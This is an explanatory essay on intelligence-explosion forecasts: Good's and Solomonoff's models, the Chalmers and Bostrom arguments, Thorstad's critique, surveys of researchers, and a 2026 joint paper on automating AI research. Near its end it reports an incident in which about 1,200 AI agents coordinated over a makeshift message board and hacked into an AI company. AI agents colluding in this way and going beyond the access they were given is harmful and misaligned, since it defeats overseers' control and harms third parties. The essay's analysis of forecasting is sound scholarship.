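# Intelligence-explosion forecasts as hypotheses: how they have been argued over, modelled and tested

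## What an intelligence-explosion forecast claims

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. It works through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Statisticians and computer scientists have forecast such an explosion since the 1960s. Their colleagues have never agreed on whether the forecasts are a hypothesis open to evidence, speculation that no observation could settle, or a distraction from real technical work.

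For most of that time, nobody could observe much of the loop in operation. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). People can therefore now count some of the things the old forecasts describe, though which ones depends on exactly what the forecasters claim.

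### Good's argument of 1965

The argument that most later versions restate comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The rest goes as follows:

1. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
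2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, so the process repeats, and human intelligence is "left far behind".

If the definition is granted, the machine must be a better designer than any human, because the definition covers every intellectual activity. An explosion also requires each machine to design a better one in turn, a step that Good left mostly implicit, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it might not. If the first machine improves on the best human design by 10%, and each successor manages half the percentage gain of the one before, improvement continues forever but levels off about 21% above the human design. Good also gave no figure for how long one round of design takes, which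 Ord calls the generation time and regards as decisive for how explosive the growth can be.

Good answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good conceded that a machine with ordinary human abilities would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He offered no evidence that human-level and superhuman machines are that close to each other.

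At the end of the paper, Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against the date he forecast and his confidence in it, but doesn't affect his conditional argument that such a machine, if built, would lead to an intelligence explosion.

Most of Good's paper covers other subjects: how brains recall information, how to estimate the probability of events that have never occurred, and how a large artificial neural network might learn the meanings of words from reward and punishment. Good did not apologise for mixing this with speculation, which he thought any endeavour needs most in its early stages. The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom later developed the intelligence-explosion argument more fully.

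### Solomonoff's model of 1985

Ray Solomonoff also combined research with forecasting. He worked on algorithmic probability, a theory that assigns probabilities to data according to the length of the computer programs that could produce them. *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) used the theory to derive search procedures for two broad classes of AI problem. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) presented a numerical model, which Good had not attempted.

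The model has two moving quantities. One is c, the size of the computer science community, counting machines that can do a computer scientist's work; the other is x, the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Two equations connect them:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first equation, R is the rate of spending on artificial computer scientists, so the community grows faster as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster as the community grows. Solomonoff set A so that a community of the original size would double x every four years, roughly the trend at the time. Put together, the equations give

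dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

and because c appears squared, it reaches infinity after a finite time for any positive rate of spending. If a year's budget buys, at starting prices, machines equal to a tenth of the human community, the wait is about 11 years. At a hundredth it is about 21.

Solomonoff then estimated dates. He guessed that hardware to match one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so hardware to match ten thousand brains, which he thought would equal the whole community, would cost 100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to 100 million. Spending ten million a year for another 11 years would then lead to what he called the "infinity point", which puts it in the mid-2030s. This assumed that researchers would first find a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years.

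He did not believe the infinite result. He noted that such results usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he doubted the assumption that computing costs would keep falling. He instead forecast a scientific community at least 100 times larger. To convey this, he asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and digital computers all arriving in a single year.

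The second equation has a more damaging problem, which can be tested against evidence. If the equation is right, twice as many researchers should make computing costs fall twice as fast. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites an economic review covering 1971 to 2014. Over that period, research productivity fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving at their usual pace only because the industry used vastly more labour and capital. Under Solomonoff's equation, the extra effort should have sped up the trend many times over. Later modellers add a term for diminishing returns, and their results then depend heavily on r, the returns to research effort.

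Solomonoff's loop also included hardware improvements. Today's forecasters worry more about a software-driven intelligence explosion, one that comes from better algorithms, data and code alone, because it could happen faster. As Chan and colleagues explain, developers can put an improved AI system to work on the next one almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

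### Three claims that need separate evidence

An intelligence-explosion forecast combines three claims. The automation claim is that AI systems can do the work of AI research. The feedback claim is that the resulting gains would sustain further gains, without more human researchers or more computing power from outside. The compression claim is that this process would fit years of progress into months, and would do so by a given date.

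The automation claim can be true even if the feedback claim is false. Ord deliberately defines recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Some newspapers, by contrast, reserve the term for systems that design their successors with no human involvement. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could make the loop fizzle out. Ideas get harder to find; experiments need computing power and training needs data; some tasks may be hard to automate; and some processes take time, such as training runs that can last three months or more.

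A loop can also sustain itself and still be too slow to be what people mean by an explosion. Thorstad calculates that if machine intelligence grew by 2% a year, compounded, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years.

In one recent case, evidence for the automation claim differed widely from evidence for the compression claim. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, studied the AI developer Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them, on average, about 12 times as productive, a gain known as uplift, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Yet METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range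 of 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR gave the staff polls very little weight, partly because people had put little effort into their answers and partly because a speed-up for individuals is not the same as a speed-up for the company.

If all the answers in the polls were accurate, they would be striking evidence that AI now does a great deal of research work, but the company would still have made about two years' progress in one year. Chan and colleagues calculate that at ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. A productivity poll can't show that progress is heading towards that pace, because the pace also depends on the parts of the work that have not sped up.

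Commentators move quickly from faster AI research to recursive self-improvement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz starts from METR's twofold speed-up and, a few lines later, puts full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away. He calls the extrapolation naive and acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. But the feedback claim depends entirely on whether bottlenecks appear, so the extrapolation assumes what most needs to be shown.

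People who assume automation will happen still disagree widely about what would follow. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports interview-based research in which the pace of progress rises by a factor of 2 to 20. It also reports an estimate by Tom Davidson, of the non-profit Forethought, that capabilities could increase a thousandfold within a year. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first multiplies the speed of progress and the second multiplies the level of capabilities.

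### When a forecast is a hypothesis

A forecast counts as a hypothesis if its author names measurable quantities, states what people would observe if it were false, and gives dates or odds that others can score. Few intelligence-explosion forecasts meet all three conditions. I. J. Good gave odds and a deadline but no way to measure intelligence. Solomonoff came closer because he used computing power per dollar, which is measurable, and his second equation is wrong if adding researchers does not make the price of computing fall faster.

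The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge was unusually careful about dates. In his 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity*, he acknowledged a complaint that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising greater-than-human intelligence "within thirty years". He therefore gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Those dates make his forecast checkable, although people may well disagree in 2030 about whether the event has happened.

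Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both claimed in 2026 that the singularity, an older and looser name for much the same event, had already arrived. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that nobody making such claims had defined the term. Without a definition, the claims can't be checked. Chan and colleagues do define an intelligence explosion, but they admit in a note that they leave stating precisely how to recognise one to future work.

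Two existing measures supply part of what is missing. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. The horizon depends heavily on the rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* puts the model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes for 80%. A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The research group Epoch AI publishes the best known, the ECI, and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. Dividing the present rate of progress on either measure by an earlier baseline rate gives an acceleration factor, such as METR's figure of about two.

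A good fit to past data is not enough to support a forecast. Thorstad cites a well-known 1960 model in which world population, then growing ever faster, became infinite in 2026. Ord proposes a sensible standard for similar models of AI. Since nobody expects growth to actually become infinite, a model succeeds if, over a substantial period, it predicts better than equally simple alternatives, such as steady exponential growth, and explains why growth is speeding up.

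These tests apply only to forecasts, and much writing on the subject takes other forms, such as thought experiments and scenarios. In a thought experiment, the writer works out what would follow from a supposition without committing to whether or when it will hold. Good's three steps are a thought experiment, but his odds for the twentieth century are a forecast. A scenario describes one detailed path through the future. Its authors may think that exact path improbable, so a wrong detail does not refute it, though any dates or probabilities they attach to it can be scored. These forms are easily confused, perhaps because, as Bostrom (2009) complained, people seldom treat humanity's future as something to hold factually correct beliefs about.

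### Dismissal, distraction, uncertainty

One of the three main responses to these forecasts is to dismiss them as untestable. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has called talk of the singularity speculative and "made up". Marcus is similarly dismissive but more specific, complaining that definitions are missing. His complaint is a strong objection to a claim that the singularity has arrived, but a weak one to an equation about the price of computing.

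Another response is that the forecasts are a distraction, whether or not anyone could test them. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that many prominent AI researchers considered Bostrom's views implausible, or a distraction from the near-term benefits and moral dilemmas of AI, which could then barely guide a robot through a door. People still make this objection, though AI's capabilities have changed. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith doubts that the explosion is the right thing to discuss. This is a judgement about where effort should go, so evidence that the loop is speeding up does not by itself answer it.

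The remaining response is to accept the forecast as a hypothesis and stay uncertain about it, as Chan and colleagues do. They judge a software-driven explosion consistent with the existing evidence, which they call preliminary and sometimes mixed, and say that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold that would set one off. They add that much of the data that could settle the matter exists only inside the companies that are automating their own research.

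## How AI researchers judged the idea, from the 2009 AAAI panel to the 2026 joint paper

In 2009, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft co-chaired an AAAI panel of AI researchers who mostly doubted the idea of an intelligence explosion. He later co-wrote the 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, which has 22 authors and treats an intelligence explosion as a real possibility.

### The panel of 2008–2009

As president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2008, Horvitz commissioned a one-year panel study of AI's long-term effects on society and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. AAAI asked the panel to review expectations of increasingly competent machines, including the prospect that machines might surpass human intelligence. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two chairs, and nearly all of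 them are computer scientists.

The panel worked in three groups. One dealt with the pace of AI and fears of losing control of it, another with shorter-term challenges, and the third with ethics and law. After several months of email and phone calls, they met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The chairs liked the association but stressed that the biologists, unlike AI researchers, had faced an urgent problem.

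Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". The panel was also sceptical about a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panel's first group suggested telling the public that these radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

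The chairs did not give that explanation themselves. They came closest when they remarked that AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" and that researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a fair reason to think that machines able to do AI research were a long way off, but it is very little evidence about what would happen once they existed, which was the subject of I. J. Good's argument. The chairs also gave no odds or dates, and named no observation that would have changed the panel's mind, so the panel's doubts were as hard to test as most of the forecasts it doubted. The chairs called the document an interim report, so they may have planned a fuller account, but it still had "Interim Report" in its title when Horvitz and Selman (2012) republished it in the book *Singularity Hypotheses*.

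The panel still considered the question open. Some members recommended research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds of it, and the chairs expected technical work to clarify how likely each kind was. More members agreed on the value of research into verifying how complex computer systems behave. The panel also urged people to pay more attention to nearer problems, such as malicious software that could learn and reason, which the chairs thought had not yet appeared.

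In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman later recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency, and that the warnings had come from outside AI and seemed alarmist. Five years after the panel, he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, which he attributed mainly to machine perception finally beginning to work. That progress is good evidence that AI was advancing faster than people had expected in 2009, but only weak evidence about whether machines could improve themselves. Horvitz's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) traces the long-running study of that name back to the panel.

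### The 2023 survey

A panel chosen by a society's president can't show what the wider field thinks. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the project collected the names of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. It emailed 18,459 working addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and got 2,778 replies, a 15% response rate.

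Only 299 people answered the question about the explosion argument. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the team showed most questions to a random fraction of respondents so that it could ask more questions.

The question presented an argument that "some people" have made. If AI systems do "nearly all research and development", then better AI "will accelerate the pace of technological progress, including further progress in AI". This loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster", and the question specified that this would take less than five years. It ended: "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?" Respondents chose one of five bands:

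| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

In the survey, 53% of respondents chose "about even" or higher for the argument, 29% thought it more likely right than wrong, and 47% thought it unlikely. Secondary accounts report the 53%, the sum of the top three bands, as the share who gave the argument even odds or better. That is slightly wrong, because the "about even" band starts at 41%. Adding the bottom three bands instead would make researchers sound more sceptical, with 71% putting the argument's probability at 60% or less.

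The question also covers less than it might appear to. It is premised on AI already doing nearly all research, so it doesn't test the automation claim. It is about technology in general, whereas "intelligence explosion" here refers to AI progress. Respondents could also agree that a loop "could" produce a tenfold speed-up without expecting one.

AI Impacts also asked other respondents directly for the probabilities of two outcomes. They were to assume that high-level machine intelligence had arrived, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within thirty. For machines vastly better than humans at all professions, the medians over the same periods were 10% and 60%. It seems fair to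 conclude from all three questions, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues do in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, that the median participant "did not overall expect an intelligence explosion" but gave it substantial credence.

AI Impacts had asked the same three questions in 2016 and 2022, and the medians hardly moved. The only one to change was the thirty-year figure for vastly superhuman machines, which was 50% in 2016. Yet between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, respondents brought forward their date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by thirteen years, from 2060 to 2047. They had come to expect the machines much sooner, without becoming noticeably more convinced that an explosion would follow. (A median within a band twenty points wide could hide a modest shift.)

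None of these numbers is strong evidence. When the team asked when all occupations would be automated, the date for an even chance was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines that can do every task, though the two questions sound much the same. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive. Grace and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because it suggests the sample was not full of people with an ideological stake in the answer. It also suggests that many respondents were giving first impressions.

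### Interviews in 2025

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report much longer conversations with far fewer people. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, which the study defines as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

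Twenty of the 25 participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because it would amplify all the other risks. Rating the risk as severe is different from expecting an explosion. In 16 of the 25 interviews, participants expressed doubts about explosive growth, on grounds such as limited computing power, so at least 11 people both rated the risk as severe and expressed such doubts. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

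Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce paradigm-shifting research, partly because nobody can reliably recognise it in advance. Both groups had exceptions, including a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work and a company researcher who expected gradual change.

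Participants explained this split in different ways. A researcher who had left a frontier company attributed it to people inside the companies having watched one objection after another turn out to be false. More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies depend on investors and have an incentive to exaggerate. Company researchers said that strong believers tend to leave academia to join the companies. Academics described social pressure not to raise the subject, and one said that anyone who does risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". These explanations could all be true, and the interviews can't show how much each one matters.

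Recruitment could explain a good part of the 20-out-of-25 figure. Seven participants came from literature searches for phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement". Eight came from conference workshops, including one on self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts made at MATS, an AI safety research training programme that also funded the study. The AI Impacts survey offers some evidence that this kind of selection matters, because respondents who had thought more about AI risks gave higher odds to extremely bad outcomes. Non-response adds further uncertainty. Another 157 people were invited but did not take part, so the share of all invitees who hold the majority view could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the 157 share it, to 97%, if all of them do.

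Recruitment probably doesn't explain everything, though. The literature search also included critics of the idea, and the interviewers asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. Even if all ten people recruited through networks were among the 20, at least ten of the other 15 were too. Field and colleagues don't break the answers down by recruitment route, so we can't say much more than this.

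The split between companies and universities is harder to attribute to recruitment, because many of the academics were also recruited through their work on the subject, yet they were more sceptical. But the comparison relies on very small groups and on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which sorted participants into categories for the charts. Some counts also depend on the wording. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve advanced research systems for internal use. According to the body of the paper, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep them internal.

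The interviewers also asked what evidence would change people's minds, and 22 of the 25 interviews contain some answer. One person would look for a model that could write 10,000 lines of correct code, and another for systems that complete 40-hour tasks. A third wanted to see an AI system train a modest-sized model almost entirely by itself, or make AI researchers ten times as productive. Going by staff polls at Anthropic, the tenfold productivity gain may already have happened, yet METR found only a roughly twofold acceleration in the company's models. A milestone can therefore be a poor sign of an explosion even when a knowledgeable person picks it in advance.

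### The joint paper of September 2026

Chan's co-authors on the paper include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern deep learning; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Another co-author, Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, was on the 2009 panel with Horvitz.

Chan and colleagues say that AI systems are on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. They are more cautious about whether this could set off an intelligence explosion, saying that preliminary evidence suggests it could. They do not say how probable an explosion is, and they base their case for urgent action on how much is at stake and how little time there might be to respond.

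For the first claim, they rely heavily on company figures. Anthropic, for example, reports that the share of its research and development work done by AI with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. They also cite an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though they note that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. As evidence against the claim, they report that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

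To show why full automation might matter so much, they estimate how many AI researchers a single company could run:

1. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the small chunks of text that language models produce) per day.
2. In one set of tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens when working on research tasks for up to eight hours, which the authors treat as one researcher's working day.
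3. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

Frontier companies currently employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that assumption could easily be wrong. It also counts only labour. Twenty million researchers sharing the same computers for their experiments would not make progress thousands of times faster, and the authors accept that researchers may duplicate each other's work.

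The paper's treatment of the four frictions is where its caution is most apparent:

| Friction | Evidence the authors cite | What they say is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Estimates from past AI progress, with central values of r above 1 | How best to measure software progress, and how much growth in computing power inflated the estimates |
| Limits on compute and data | Limited data pointing to no software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs | Whether experiments must in fact grow that way, and how widely AI can learn from its own checked attempts |
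| Hard-to-automate tasks | A theoretical model in which fast enough automation overcomes them | Which tasks will stay hard, and how much they would slow progress |
| Slow processes, such as training runs | No direct evidence, only possible workarounds | How far the workarounds can go |

Only the first row contains numerical evidence in favour of an explosion. The model in the third row covers automation of both software and hardware research, so it does not directly support an explosion driven by software alone. The paper is right that an explosion is consistent with the existing evidence, but for three of the four frictions, this is mostly because there is little evidence.

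Some of this evidence also comes from the paper's own authors. Clark co-wrote one of the Anthropic reports it cites, and Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek, who are also authors, helped write the theoretical model. This overlap is normal in a small field, but it means the long list of names adds less independent confirmation than it might seem to.

Their requests to governments follow from these gaps. The first is that companies report standard measures of how much of their research AI does and how fast their systems are improving. Outside auditors would check these measures, perhaps from inside the companies. To estimate r properly, for instance, researchers need to know how companies divide their spending between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI systems that do research.

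The second request is for ways to slow or steer an explosion. The options include safety conditions for continuing development, limits on how fast capabilities may rise, ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and tools for verifying international agreements. The authors warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favoured one. Their last request is for preparation, such as emergency plans and defences against biological attack, because these can take years to build.

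The reporting requirements look worthwhile even to someone who thinks an explosion unlikely, because they would supply the evidence needed to show that it is unlikely. The case for constraints depends much more on how likely an explosion is, although preparing an option to pause is less burdensome than using it.

### What changed, and what opinion can establish

The most obvious change since the 2009 AAAI panel is that AI systems doing AI research can now be observed. In 2026, Chan and colleagues could cite measurements of such systems at work, though companies made many of the measurements themselves. Loss of control has also become less hypothetical. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests, coordinated over a makeshift message board and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident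 is close to the malicious use of learning and reasoning that the panel's shorter-term group had imagined, except that no human criminal directed it, and it fell short of the large-scale loss of control that the panel doubted.

It is less clear how much opinion has changed, because the exercises drew on different people and used different methods. Horvitz and Selman summarised the overall mood of a group chosen to examine the subject. The 2026 paper represents only people willing to sign it, including economists, a philosopher and policy researchers as well as computer scientists. Comparing the two documents can't show that opinion in the field has changed, or even that Horvitz and McIlraith have changed their views, since the 2009 report does not record individual views. Among the exercises here, only AI Impacts put the same questions to broad samples of the field over time, and the median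 answers on an explosion barely moved between 2016 and 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes another AI Impacts survey, conducted in 2024, but even that came before most of the automation that Chan and colleagues report.

Commercial interest has also grown. According to Chan and colleagues, frontier companies now spend a larger share of the US economy than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined, and they openly aim to automate AI research. A company raising money benefits if investors believe its products will soon improve themselves, which is a reason to discount its staff's predictions. It is less of a reason to discount Pachocki's and Clark's support for audits and possible limits on their own employers, although such rules can burden smaller competitors more.

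Experts have not been especially good at forecasting AI progress. In one panel, the median expert expected the best AI systems to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The researchers of 2009, by contrast, had been disappointed by how slow progress was. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says that surveys may over-represent researchers optimistic about the field's potential.

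Selman remembered that in 2009 only outsiders took the hypothesis seriously. Expert opinion establishes that this is no longer true, which makes the hypothesis harder to dismiss without argument. But expert opinion can't settle whether r is above 1 or whether experiments will run short of computing power. On those questions, researchers inside the companies can help more by reporting what they have seen than by forecasting. They know which tasks they have handed over to AI and how long their experiments wait for a free machine, and auditors could check their answers against company records.

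## Thorstad's argument that the hypothesis lacks evidence, and the replies

Surveys and signatures show what experts believe about an intelligence explosion, but they are little help in judging whether the belief is well founded. David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom gave the most developed philosophical arguments that an explosion would happen. In 2024 David Thorstad published a long criticism of both, arguing that the hypothesis needs very strong assumptions about growth that nobody has adequately supported. In reply, his critics dispute his reasons and defend a more modest claim.

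### Chalmers: gains that do not shrink

Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), starts from Good's argument and breaks it into steps. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a typical human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then goes:

1. There will be AI.
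2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

Chalmers allows that something could prevent any of these steps, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the next machine. The explosion happens in the third step, which needs an extra assumption. Without it, the series could level off, as Good's could.

To rule this out, Chalmers proposes the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence "always" brings a gain of the same proportion in skill at designing intelligent machines. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer would then design a successor at least another 10% more intelligent, and so on. At exactly 10% per generation, intelligence grows a thousandfold in about 73 generations, which takes about six years if each generation takes a month and 73 years if each takes a year. So the thesis keeps the loop going, but the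 growth is explosive only if the generations are also short.

Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is brief. He points out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains would stay proportional over many rounds. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Both objections seem right to the extent that one anecdote can't support a thesis containing the word "always", although Chalmers only needs the thesis to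 hold until AI++.

### Bostrom: design effort divided by resistance

Bostrom's argument, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, uses a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort going into a system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Suppose the system does its own design work, so that effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, though perhaps slowly. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I² and reaches infinity in a finite time.

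Bostrom's example uses falling recalcitrance. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. These figures fit the equation

dI/dt = c·I·(1 + I)

where the 1 stands for human designers who keep working at a constant rate, the second I stands for the machine, which begins by matching them, and c has the value at which the humans alone would double I every 18 months.

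Bostrom cites Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a reason to expect recalcitrance to fall. If machines doubled in capacity every 18 months while human effort stayed roughly constant, each further unit of capacity must have become easier to add. Thorstad replies that effort did not stay constant, since the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He also argues that transistor counts are a poor measure of intelligence.

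The second point is a much stronger objection. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times over that period, or roughly two to three millionfold, so even though effort rose eighteenfold, the effort per added unit of capacity fell enormously. Bostrom's assumption would be roughly right if intelligence rose in proportion to chip capacity, but it fails if a chip with a million times the transistors makes a machine far less than a million times as intelligent.

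Bostrom also suggests five ways in which recalcitrance might stay low. Engineers could simplify the first computer emulation of a human brain so that it ran faster, train a system on far more text, or give it better hardware. A single software insight might suddenly produce superintelligence, or a system might become good enough at general reasoning to improve itself. Thorstad finds the first three plausible but says they don't show that gains would continue for long. For example, reading the entire Library of Congress would surely help a machine, but humans already have access to that text. He thinks the last two restate the hope behind the hypothesis without giving evidence for it. That is a fair criticism of them as forecasts, but both could still happen.

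### A strong claim and a weak one

The two sides partly argue about different claims. Thorstad argues against the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until they are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Chalmers, replying to 26 commentaries on his paper, likewise defined an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise to intelligence far above the human level. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He also sets aside weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration.

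*Rebooting the Singularity*, by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought, replies to Thorstad and other recent critics. It separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one and argues that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. It also defends the strong version with a mathematical model and evidence from past progress in machine learning. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk, makes a similar distinction, describing the most extreme scenarios as "highly improbable" but finding it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly bring changes relevant to safety.

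That gives Thorstad much of what he wanted, but it leaves a claim that many people would still call an intelligence explosion. This weak claim needs a number before anyone can test it, because "safety-relevant" is not a quantity. A reasonable choice is that AI progress runs at ten times its present pace for a year and then slows down. This would not require machines as far beyond us in intelligence as we are beyond mice.

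### The burden of proof

Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it starts with a low probability, so that it takes strong evidence to make it credible. He says it isn't enough to show that very fast growth is physically possible or that our evidence doesn't rule it out.

The force of this rule about evidence depends on why the starting probability should be low. Thorstad's best support is that fast growth usually ends. Forecasters now expect world population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100, though the 1960 model had it reaching infinity in 2026. Anyone who expects machine intelligence to keep growing through many orders of magnitude therefore has to explain why it would be an exception.

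The weak claim needs less evidence than the strong one. If progress accelerates without a break through several orders of magnitude, it will probably also run ten times faster for a year, but the reverse isn't true. The weak claim must therefore be at least about as probable as the strong one, and it could be much more probable. Population growth is at most weak evidence against it, because a quantity can grow a great deal before it flattens out.

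How much evidence people need for the hypothesis also depends on what they plan to do if they accept it. Thorstad gives the example of optimists who might pay to have their brains preserved, perhaps while still alive, in the hope that a later superintelligence will upload them. The procedure is fatal, so anyone considering it should want to be very confident. Asking companies to measure how quickly their research is speeding up requires much less confidence. Thorstad concludes that substantial confidence in the hypothesis is inappropriate, and this seems right for the strong version. But he also says that its falsity "should be uncontroversial". That is a strong claim too, and failing to find good arguments for a hypothesis doesn't show that it is false.

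### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad argues that discoveries get harder to make once the easy ones are gone, like catching fish in a pond that nobody restocks. Of his reasons for doubting the hypothesis, this one has the best evidence. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. His example from computing is the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research.

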